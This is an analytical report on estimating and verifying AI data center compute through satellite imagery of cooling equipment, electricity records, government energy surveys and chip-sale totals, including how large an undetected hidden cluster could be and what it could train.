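Chip power is the most power the chip alone can draw. The two overheads multiply it to account for the rest of the server (1.82 for an H100) and the computing equipment outside the server (1.14). An H100 therefore needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, and Larkfield's 50,000 H100s need 73 megawatts. The earlier figure of 64 megawatts covered only the servers. For servers with chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI replaces the two overheads with a single factor of 1.74.

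The formula works only if the analyst knows which type of chip is inside the building, which photographs of the roof don't show. Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, assuming that chips start operating one quarter after they are sold. For example, a Google site that opened in early 2026 would have a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips.

The ownership estimates for xAI, and partly those for Amazon, come from the companies' data centers. Using them to infer which chips those data centers contain could be circular, so Epoch AI infers chip types only from ownership data that doesn't depend on its data center work. The xAI and Amazon figures still can't serve as independent checks on the database.

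The choice of chip has a large effect on the result. At Omaha, Epoch AI assigns 79 megawatts to each building, but 40,000 H100-equivalents to the first, which opened in 2024, and 111,000 to the third, which opened in 2026 with newer TPUs. Applying the same ratios to the 191 megawatts implied by the cooling towers gives a much wider range:

| | Chips as in Building 1 (2024) | Chips as in Building 3 (2026) |
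|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 510 | about 1,400 |
| Total at 79 MW | 40,000 | 111,000 |
| Total at 191 MW | 97,000 | 269,000 |

The highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest, even though the cooling capacity is known almost exactly. An analyst who knows when the building opened can rule out one of the columns, but needs information from inside the building to choose between the rows.

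### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI has found documents giving the true cooling capacity of two sites, and the model's estimates were almost exactly right for both. For other sites, it compared the model's estimates with less direct evidence, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. The estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of those values.

That range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly to fit the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be half or twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, although Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

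Epoch AI's IT power estimates have a margin of error of a factor of 1.4 for 80 percent of sites, so one site in five falls outside that range. The Federation of American Scientists says Epoch AI's estimates for the Colossus site in Memphis range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

Average power use at these data centers is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because some machines are idle or under maintenance.

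### Abilene, where many sources agree

Checking an estimate against a second source is the best protection against error. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six values for the facility power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy. The site's substations support this choice, since their capacities of 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt come to 150 megawatts for each of the eight buildings.

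A further check came in September 2026, when Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that six buildings with 618 megawatts had been delivered to its customer. That is 103 megawatts per building, the same as Epoch AI's figure for IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, it implies a facility power of 144 megawatts per building. But Crusoe, which developed the site, had already reported 103 megawatts, so the match shows that two business partners gave consistent numbers and is only weak evidence that counting fans works.

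Even at this closely watched site, the recent figures contain some guesswork. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists all eight buildings as operational from November 1, totaling 1.02 million H100-equivalents. The latest image dates from July, and Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so a quarter of the listed compute depends on a comparison between buildings. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 looked in March the way Building 3 had looked the previous September, and that Building 3 had started operating seven months after the September image. But its own timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, eight months after that image, which would put Building 8's start in late November.

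Dates further ahead are even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Abilene would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. Epoch AI's current timeline dates that to November 2026. The announcement also forecast that Fairwater's first phase would be ready in March 2026, which was only a few weeks too early, and that the whole campus would be finished by September 2027. Epoch AI now expects the campus to be finished in May 2028, with a different set of buildings.

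### Fairwater and the wrong kind of fan

When Epoch AI first analyzed Fairwater, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. Evaporating water carries away far more heat than dry air does, so a fan of the same size provides much more cooling in a tower than in a condenser. Epoch AI now lists 369 megawatts of IT power for the first building, about a quarter of the original result.

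The researchers noticed the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was far too high for a building of that size. They might have missed an error of 50 percent. Using several sources, as at Abilene, helps catch such errors, but not every site has a detailed permit or an owner who discloses details. Epoch AI publishes a spreadsheet of its calculations for each site, so outsiders can at least check which type of cooling it assumed.

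### Comparing photographs with what companies say

The Federation of American Scientists, a research organization, used satellite images to check companies' statements about two sites. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't an independent check of the cooling model. It mainly shows how satellite images can be used to detect misleading announcements or permit violations.

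The first site is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that construction had begun on the 100-megawatt facility, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this by showing disturbed ground. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and parts of the frame still appeared to be missing in late August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

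Khazna first promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The April press release moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026, which fits the progress visible in the images much better.

The second site is Colossus in Memphis, where xAI used gas turbines for power. Its permits allowed 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered airplane in spring 2025 showed 35, a discrepancy that neither source would have revealed alone. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received permission for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

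Analysts can also estimate a substation's capacity from its size. At Colossus, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation, and another looked about as large, which suggested a similar capacity. The utility later announced that the site would receive another 150 megawatts through the second substation. This kind of comparison works when similar equipment with a known capacity stands nearby.

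### How much of the world's AI compute the database covers

Epoch AI's estimate of 46 percent coverage in December 2026 has a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because coverage is a ratio of two uncertain numbers.

The denominator is the world total, which is at least as uncertain as the chip sales estimates it is based on and also depends on how many chips buyers haven't installed yet.

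Epoch AI's headline figure is the total compute at the 96 listed sites. Errors at individual sites would mostly cancel out in this total if they were unrelated, but some probably affect many sites at once. For example, if chips usually take two quarters to come into use instead of one, Epoch AI has assumed that many buildings contain newer, faster chips than they do.

Modest errors in opposite directions could produce a range this wide. If the listed sites had 25 percent more compute than estimated and the world total were 25 percent lower, coverage would be 77 percent. With both errors reversed, it would be 28 percent.

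Coverage has also changed quickly, which is why a much lower figure is in circulation. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. That percentage evidently comes from the database's launch in November 2025, when its 13 sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. Applying it to the newer world total, as they did, gives about 3 million, which matches neither the launch figure nor the database's count when they wrote.

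By March 31, 2026, the database had reached 5.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. In September it covered 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of the increase since the launch came from adding sites, so the early figure mainly reflected how much work Epoch AI had done rather than how much its method could find.

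Compute can be missing from Epoch AI's database without being hidden, because Epoch AI generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and studies the largest ones first.

### What the method misses

Sites below 100 megawatts are the largest known gap because they are numerous and get less press coverage. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) compiles data on 403 hyperscale centers with an average capacity of 40 megawatts. The researchers used satellite imagery to identify them, according to *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026). Epoch AI's 96 sites average 157 megawatts of IT power. Many of the 403 centers may contain few or no AI chips, so the count can't be converted into missing AI compute, but it shows how many buildings someone would have to examine.

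Some large buildings are hard to measure even after Epoch AI has found them. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The cooling model doesn't cover this design, so Epoch AI has to rely on a permit or on Amazon's own disclosures. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks produce more heat.

Outside the United States, the main difficulty is often a lack of published permits. Local governments decide what to put online, and many countries publish much less than American counties do. Only three of the 86 sites in the September version of the database were in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that charts the data. This does not mean that China has few large AI data centers.

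Researchers can estimate a site's compute without American-style permits, as Epoch AI did for the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It counted the cooling towers, looked for moving fans and found a local government announcement that one building was complete. It estimates 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate for a building still under construction relies on two reported figures that satellite images can't verify. It started from a reported capacity of 100,000 Huawei chips, then reduced that number because only about 76 percent of the racks in the area were reportedly occupied.

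Identifying who owns and who uses the chips at a site is a separate problem. Epoch AI names an owner at 86 of its 96 sites and a user at 71, and marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. It is confident that OpenAI uses the Abilene site, because the companies have announced it. It lists Google DeepMind as the user at Omaha but marks this as speculative.

Better cameras would help with only some of these problems. An intelligence agency's satellites could count smaller fans, but they couldn't reveal the terms of the rental contract. Thermal cameras might show whether a data center is running, but not what its chips are running. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, fine enough to pick out individual buildings.

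## Electricity records and energy surveys

A data center's electricity meter records how much power the site actually draws, whereas photographs of its cooling equipment indicate how much it could draw. Nearly every site on the grid has a meter, including those no one has photographed. But only a few organizations hold the readings, and the public mostly gets state or national totals.

### Who has the records

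A data center's operator knows the most about its electricity use, because it can take measurements at several points inside the building and separate the power used by the computers from the power used for cooling. Its utility knows the total that passes through the meter. The grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, knows roughly how much power each large customer may need at its peak. A state regulator may see the supply contract if it has to approve a special rate.

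Larkfield's 50,000 H100s need 73 megawatts of IT power at full capacity. With a PUE of 1.3 and average use at 70 percent of capacity, the site would consume about 580 gigawatt-hours a year, and the utility would know its actual consumption almost exactly. The utility might not know Larkfield's name, since Larkfield rents the building and the landlord may pay the bill. It would have no reason to ask which AI developer leases the chips.

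Little of this information becomes public. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, says that contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential, and that landowners and officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements. State totals are easier to get. In Oregon, data centers' share of electricity use rose from about 3 percent to about 23 percent in a decade, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). Such totals can show that data centers are expanding rapidly, but they don't identify the owners.

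Some grid operators want better records of their large customers. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 states, including Ohio, where Larkfield's site is. Its members endorsed a voluntary registry of large customers, but its board decided this would not do enough to prevent shortages, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026). In July 2026 the board proposed to register all new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, recording their location, service area and whether they have their own power supply. Federal regulators have since approved the registry, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

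Larkfield's site could draw about 95 megawatts, so it would be in the registry if it were a new customer. But PJM wants the registry so it can reduce some customers' power during a shortage, which doesn't require knowing about chips or tenants.

### What a large steady load looks like

A town's demand for electricity rises in the morning and falls at night, but a data center's is much flatter because its computers work around the clock. Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. If Larkfield's site averages 66 megawatts and peaks at 80, its load factor is 83 percent, far higher than a town's.

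Other customers have a similar profile. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, and the ordinary cloud data centers that store files and host websites also run day and night. So do cryptocurrency mines, which use thousands of specialized machines to repeat one kind of calculation and earn digital money. These machines can't train an AI model, but they can use just as much electricity. A photograph can usually rule out a smelter, but it may not show whether a building holds AI servers or other computers.

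Hourly electricity data can help identify cryptocurrency miners, because many of them switch off when electricity is expensive. This clue may become less reliable, because PJM proposes to pay large customers whose power it curtails during a shortage, and an AI data center could then show the same dips in use.

AI training can leave a more distinctive trace. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, which can make a large site's power use swing by tens of megawatts within seconds. Billing records usually don't show these swings because they average power use over 15 minutes or an hour. A 10-second drop of 40 megawatts lowers a 15-minute average by only 0.4 megawatts. A utility could install faster instruments, but operators can smooth the swings with batteries, and electric furnaces in steelworks cause sudden swings too.

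A site can also change its business without changing its electricity use much. CoreWeave and several other AI cloud operators started out mining cryptocurrency. If a mine converted to AI, its utility might notice only a few months of low demand while workers replaced the machines.

### Power generated on site

Utility records cover only the electricity that the grid delivers. If a data center generates electricity with its own gas turbines, that electricity is "behind the meter" and doesn't appear in the utility's sales.

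Utility records can omit a large share of a data center's demand when it generates power on site. Epoch AI estimates 147 megawatts for each of the eight buildings in Abilene, or about 1,180 megawatts in total, and the turbines there had an initial capacity of 360 megawatts. If they ran at full output while the campus drew its maximum, the utility would see 31 percent less than the true demand. A data center with no grid connection would not appear in the utility's records.

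On-site generation is becoming more common. The Trump administration is encouraging companies to build their own power supplies, and many are choosing natural gas, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. But gas turbines leave other evidence, because they normally need an air-quality permit and a supplier has to sell the gas. A turbine that converts 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity needs about 1,030 megawatts of gas to produce 360 megawatts of power, so an official with the supplier's records could estimate how much electricity is generated on site.

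### Why connection requests exaggerate

A developer has to ask a utility for a grid connection long before a new data center uses any power, but these requests overstate future AI compute because applying costs much less than building. A developer may apply in three places for one 100-megawatt project, which then appears as 300 megawatts of demand. Other applicants have neither a tenant nor financing and hope to sell the site once a utility has promised it power.

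Utilities and states are trying to discourage speculative data center applications, according to *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026). One method is to set special rates for large customers, which can require a deposit or a minimum payment. Martucci lists the way utilities make their profits as one complication. American utilities generally earn a return on what they invest in the grid, which gives them a reason to believe high demand forecasts.

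PJM forecasts 70 gigawatts of new demand from data centers and other large customers by 2038, about three and a half times the facility power of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database. Nobody knows how much of that demand will materialize. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the US Energy Department wants PJM to be able to track whether each project enters service or "is delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The department wants to charge the cost of new power plants to the customers that caused it, but the same records would also show what fraction of the requested projects get built.

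### The American surveys

Asking operators is the most direct way to learn how much electricity data centers use, including what they generate themselves. In the United States, this is the job of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency.

In 2024 the EIA began a survey of cryptocurrency miners under emergency authority. Kearney reported for Reuters that the survey stopped after mining companies sued, claiming it was rushed and invasive.

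The agency has the legal power to require answers. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office, a 1974 law explicitly lets it demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". The 2024 attempt therefore seems to have failed because of the emergency procedure, not a lack of authority.

In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched three voluntary pilot studies of data center energy use, covering Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. It had identified 196 companies that operate data centers in these regions. The EIA planned to ask each company about the energy use of at least one site in the region, using online forms in the two states and interviews in the Northern Virginia and DC area (EIA, 2026). A company with 20 sites could meet the request by describing a single site of its choice.

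The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, cooling and server metrics. In an April letter to Warren, EIA (2026) said it was also asking about on-site generation and power usage effectiveness (PUE), but each respondent would get only some questions. Answers were due by May. A second round in at least three more states was supposed to finish by September 30, and a mandatory national survey would follow. The agency said the results would not be official statistics, though it could use them in public reports.

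In late November, Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results from the pilots, so outsiders still don't know how many of the 196 companies replied or what they reported.

On November 27, 2026, the EIA published a notice proposing Form EIA-872, an annual national survey of data centers designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT power, enough for about 690 H100s. The agency expects 1,400 respondents, who would each need about nine hours to complete the form. Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and the White House budget office must then approve the form. The EIA plans to run the survey in 2027 to collect data for 2026.

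The notice does not confirm that answers will be mandatory, although Warren's office announced in April that the senators had "secured" a mandatory requirement. It also doesn't list the questions, so it isn't clear whether the survey will separate AI from other computing.

Even if every respondent cooperated fully, the public would see only aggregate figures, because the EIA would collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality law that restricts the use of identifiable data to statistical purposes. For the same reason, an AI regulator could not simply get Larkfield's form from the EIA and use it to send an inspector.

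Congress may have created another way to get this information. 商傳媒 reports that it passed a bill on December 1 ordering the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey. Utilities fill in the form, so it would probably miss electricity that data centers generate themselves.

### The European Union's compulsory database

The European Union already requires data centers to report under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). The regulation applies to every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for only about 340 H100s. Operators had to file their first reports by September 15, 2024, and then by May 15 every year from 2025. Each report covers the previous calendar year.

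An operator must report the data center's name, owner, municipality, opening date, installed IT power, floor area and energy consumption. It must measure energy at every supply point, including backup generators, and count fuel used for cooling, so the rules cover some of the energy that utility records miss.

The form doesn't name the customers, and a company that rents out space can collect its tenants' figures anonymously. The official categories don't separate AI from other computing either. They describe only whether a company runs its own equipment, rents out space or rents out servers. An official could still divide the IT power by the floor area of the computer rooms. A very high result would suggest AI chips, because their racks draw so much power.

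In the first round, apparently only about 770 facilities reported, or 36 percent of the more than 2,000 required to, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, which summarizes the Commission's 2025 technical report. Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026) says the Commission considered only 80 percent of the submitted data accurate and reliable. If the errors were spread evenly across facilities, the database would have reliable figures for about 29 percent of those required to report. The share of electricity use it covers could be much higher or lower, depending on whether the large facilities reported.

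The EU's response rate suggests that the American survey could also be incomplete, because a legal duty alone did not produce a complete count. The EU's number of eligible sites is itself an estimate, so the Commission can't be sure how many are missing.

### The dispute over secrecy

The European Commission can see every submission, and each national government can see those from its own territory. The public gets totals for each country and for the whole EU, which the Commission displays on an online dashboard. The regulation makes everything about an individual data center confidential.

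Schmidt and Joyner traced this clause to Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The Commission had already said in its December 2023 draft that it would publish data in aggregated form. In early 2024, both organizations suggested adding the same article, which classified individual figures as commercially sensitive and so protected them from freedom of information requests. The final text included it almost word for word.

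Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. The EU directive behind the database requires governments to make operators publish energy data, except for trade secrets. Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, argues that authorities should decide case by case what qualifies for protection, whereas the clause automatically treats every figure as secret.

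An EU official replied anonymously that the Commission had, as usual, considered the comments it received and adopted a text reflecting them. Microsoft said it supports more transparency while protecting confidential business information. According to the journalists' sources, Commission staff also feared that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. That could happen, but most operators had not reported even when their figures were kept secret.

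In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause, but the Commission had signaled it would keep most of it, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026).

The European Commission has since proposed to publish a little more. Its new rating-scheme regulation (European Commission, 2026), released on September 21, would introduce public labels for individual data centers. Parliament and the member states had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels are due by August 15, 2027, and will grade PUE and water efficiency from A to G, according to the law firm Linklaters' summary of the July draft.

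The labels could help the public confirm that a site exists, but they would be a poor guide to its size because a small site can have the same PUE as a large one.

### Comparing the chips with the world's electricity

If chip makers had sold far more AI chips than analysts think, the extra chips should show up in the world's electricity use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, as Enlit World reported in April 2026. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts. In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the AI chips it had counted would draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding overhead.

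Taken at face value, these numbers give AI chips about 18 percent of the total. But 55 gigawatts is the average use of whole data centers, whereas 10 gigawatts is the maximum draw of the bare chips, so the second number needs several corrections:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, at full power | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| Add other computing equipment (× 1.74 to 2.07) | 17 GW | 21 GW |
| Add cooling and losses (× 1.1 to 1.3) | 19 GW | 27 GW |
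| Average share installed during 2025 (× 0.5 to 0.7) | 10 GW | 19 GW |
| Average use (× 0.6 to 0.8) | 6 GW | 15 GW |

The multipliers for computing equipment and average use come from Epoch AI's work on data centers. The share of the chips installed is a rough guess, because many of them were sold during 2025 and ran for only part of the year or not at all.

AI chips probably accounted for between 10 and 27 percent of data centers' electricity in 2025. The simple ratio of 18 percent falls inside this range only because the corrections partly cancel each other out.

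The chip count therefore fits within the electricity total, but a much larger count would too. If data centers had run only AI, 55 gigawatts would have been enough for about four to ten times as many chips. Other computing uses a lot of that power, but nobody has measured how much, so the comparison can rule out only a very large undercount.

The yearly increase in demand is a somewhat better test. The IEA estimated 415 terawatt-hours for 2024, so average demand grew by 8 gigawatts in 2025. If AI chips averaged 10 gigawatts in 2025, about twice as much as the year before, they account for 5 of those 8 gigawatts. If there were twice as many AI chips as this assumes, their demand would have grown by 10 gigawatts, and demand from all other computing would have had to fall. That would be surprising, though errors in the two annual estimates could hide the extra growth.

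A more basic weakness of both tests is that estimates of electricity use often start from equipment sales. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that American data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030. It multiplies expected equipment shipments by modeled electricity use per device, then adds electricity for cooling. If the shipment data omit a batch of chips, the estimate omits their electricity too, so the two totals can agree even when both are wrong.

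Guidi and colleagues started from buildings instead and estimated that 403 hyperscale data centers used at least 2.1 percent of American electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, or about 82 terawatt-hours. That implies an average draw of 9.4 gigawatts, or 58 percent of the sites' combined capacity, close to the 60 to 80 percent that Epoch AI considers typical. This total is also an estimate rather than a sum of meter readings, and it doesn't separate AI from other work. Form EIA-872 could provide a more independent total if enough operators answer it.

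Even an exact figure for the world's data center electricity use would not reveal a secret project. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have taken to China would use about 8 terawatt-hours a year if they were all H100s, less than 2 percent of the world total of 485 terawatt-hours. An official with meter readings for individual sites would have a much better chance of finding the chips.

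## How large a hidden data center could be

Photographs and electricity records are most useful when an analyst already knows which building to study. Finding a data center that nobody has mentioned requires searching a huge number of buildings and recognizing the right one.

Most data centers missing from public lists are simply undisclosed, like the cluster run by Larkfield, the hypothetical cloud operator. Data centers that someone is trying to conceal are a harder case, and there is much less evidence about them.

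### A test on satellite images

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite image shows a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

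The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the sample included, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If the classifier recognized 30 out of 30, it could still miss up to about 10 percent of other such sites. A score of 300 out of 300 would lower that to about 1 percent.

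They don't give the false-alarm rate either, which is how often the classifier mistakes another building for a data center. That rate matters because a program could find every large data center by flagging every large building. The test is also weak evidence about concealed data centers, because Clymer could only use sites that someone had already found.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's figures for IT power, 10 megawatts can run about 7,000 H100s, or enough newer Blackwell chips to match 12,000 H100s. An inconspicuous building can therefore hold more compute with each generation of chips, even if satellite images and classifiers stay the same.

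### Why small sites look ordinary

The cooling equipment that gives away a large data center becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Typical cooling | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers | Small outdoor condensers |
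| Where else such equipment is common | Very large buildings | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Nearly half of commercial buildings |
| Data centers worldwide with at least this much power | 335–1,325 | 1,325–30,000 | 10,000–30,000 |
| Other customers with a similar steady load | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills | Hospitals, cold-storage warehouses | Many ordinary businesses |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of large towers beside such a small building is suspicious. But some data centers, even very large ones, have no cooling towers. The campus in Abilene, which draws more than 100 times as much power as this cluster, uses air-cooled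 chillers.

Cooling towers are usually uneconomical for a data center of 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the chillers it uses instead look the same as those on a hospital. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units resemble ordinary air conditioning. Sharper photographs from an airplane or drone don't help much, because they still show only the outside of the building.

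Electricity records become less useful as sites shrink, because more customers use similar amounts of power. A utility will notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but other customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, have one too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 such mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A 0.1-megawatt data center uses no more power than many of the country's millions of businesses with refrigerators or telephone equipment.

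Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that researchers can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, unless the owners are hiding them. They think nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

This range is an informed guess. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, which shows that a site of that size can be detected but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. They also say concealment is under-investigated. No published test has measured how often investigators find deliberately hidden data centers.

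### How many buildings would need a second look

Even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms when nearly all the buildings it examines are innocent. Suppose an analyst runs one on a million commercial and industrial buildings, ten of which are hidden data centers, and it recognizes all ten. Since Clymer's false-alarm rate isn't available, the rates below are assumptions:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Innocent buildings flagged | Hidden sites as a share of all flagged buildings |
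|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the analyst would have to check about 10,000 buildings to find ten hidden data centers. The classifier would also correctly flag ordinary data centers, which someone would have to check against a list of known sites.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 percent isn't especially pessimistic. If 3 percent of smaller buildings have a cooling tower, a program that looked only for towers would flag 30,000 buildings in a million. A good classifier has to detect whether the towers are too large for the building. To be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.01 percent, a tester would have to run it on about 30,000 ordinary buildings without a single false alarm.

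Checking 10,000 buildings is manageable for a government. At ten minutes per image, one analyst would need about ten months. Buying a new, sharp image of every building at $500 each would cost $5 million. If the analyst could rule out 95 percent of the buildings from the images, officials would have to check the remaining 500 against permits and electricity records or visit them.

The second look helps only if a closer image reveals something new. For a 10-megawatt site it probably would, because an analyst could count and measure the cooling equipment. At 1 megawatt, the closer image would often show only the same chiller in more detail, and about 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers. A search for these smaller sites could therefore leave tens of thousands of candidates per million buildings even after the second look.

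Combining images with electricity records would shorten the list. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two methods as independent, but the methods share some errors. A large hospital has big chillers and uses a lot of electricity at night, so it could look suspicious in both the images and the records.

### An upper limit from untraced chips

Investigators can estimate how large a hidden data center could be from the number of chips available to fill it, without searching for the building. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 4.5 million had no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of those, which would leave around 1 million unaccounted for. They use that 1 million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

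The limit of one million H100-equivalents is too high to be of much use for a single site. It would be about as much compute as the whole Abilene campus has, and construction on that scale would be hard to miss. The limit is more informative when applied to all hidden sites together, but it would still allow ten clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

It isn't a strict limit either, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies but doesn't locate them. A company with a million traced chips could install 5 percent of them at an undisclosed site without changing the ownership figures.

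The estimate of the world total, 20 million H100-equivalents, also isn't precise enough to reveal a hidden data center. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5 percent of that total, and a cluster of 10,000 is 0.05 percent. If the total is off by 3 percent, the error is 600,000 H100-equivalents, six times the size of the larger cluster.

The actual errors can easily exceed 3 percent. Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell chips alone was more than a million H100-equivalents below Nvidia's own count.

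The delay between sale and installation adds another error. If installation takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, about 4 million H100-equivalents had been sold but weren't yet running at the end of 2025. Making the delay a week longer or shorter changes that number by about 300,000. An auditor who compared sales with installed chips could mistake a slow delivery for a secret cluster, or the reverse.

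National totals are even less certain. ChinaTalk reports two independent estimates that both put China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but describes the figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten.

Governments could narrow these errors by tracking individual chips through sales and delivery records. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes they would do this in Plan A, its scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario. The remaining 1.5 percent of the 2025 total would be 300,000 H100-equivalents.

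A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, quotes a more detailed estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range corresponds to 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

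### What a hidden site could train

In September 2024, the largest AI data center had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A hidden site at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range would have matched that capacity. The largest data center's capacity has since doubled about every seven months, so the same hidden site would now be small compared with the largest data centers.

A hidden data center could still do a lot of training. The next table shows how long a single training run would take at 40 percent of peak speed. The first column of times is for 10^24 FLOP, the lowest training limit in the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took 10^26 FLOP or less, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27.

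| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 145 days | 40 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 14 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 145 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 14 days | 145 days |

A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could therefore repeat the largest of these training runs in about five months. A site of 10,000 would need four years, and the model would be badly out of date by then. However, the smaller site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

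These times cover only the final run, and a secret project would probably need compute for its own experiments too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 17 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as the largest site in the table. A secret project could more easily copy a known method than keep up with the leading companies.

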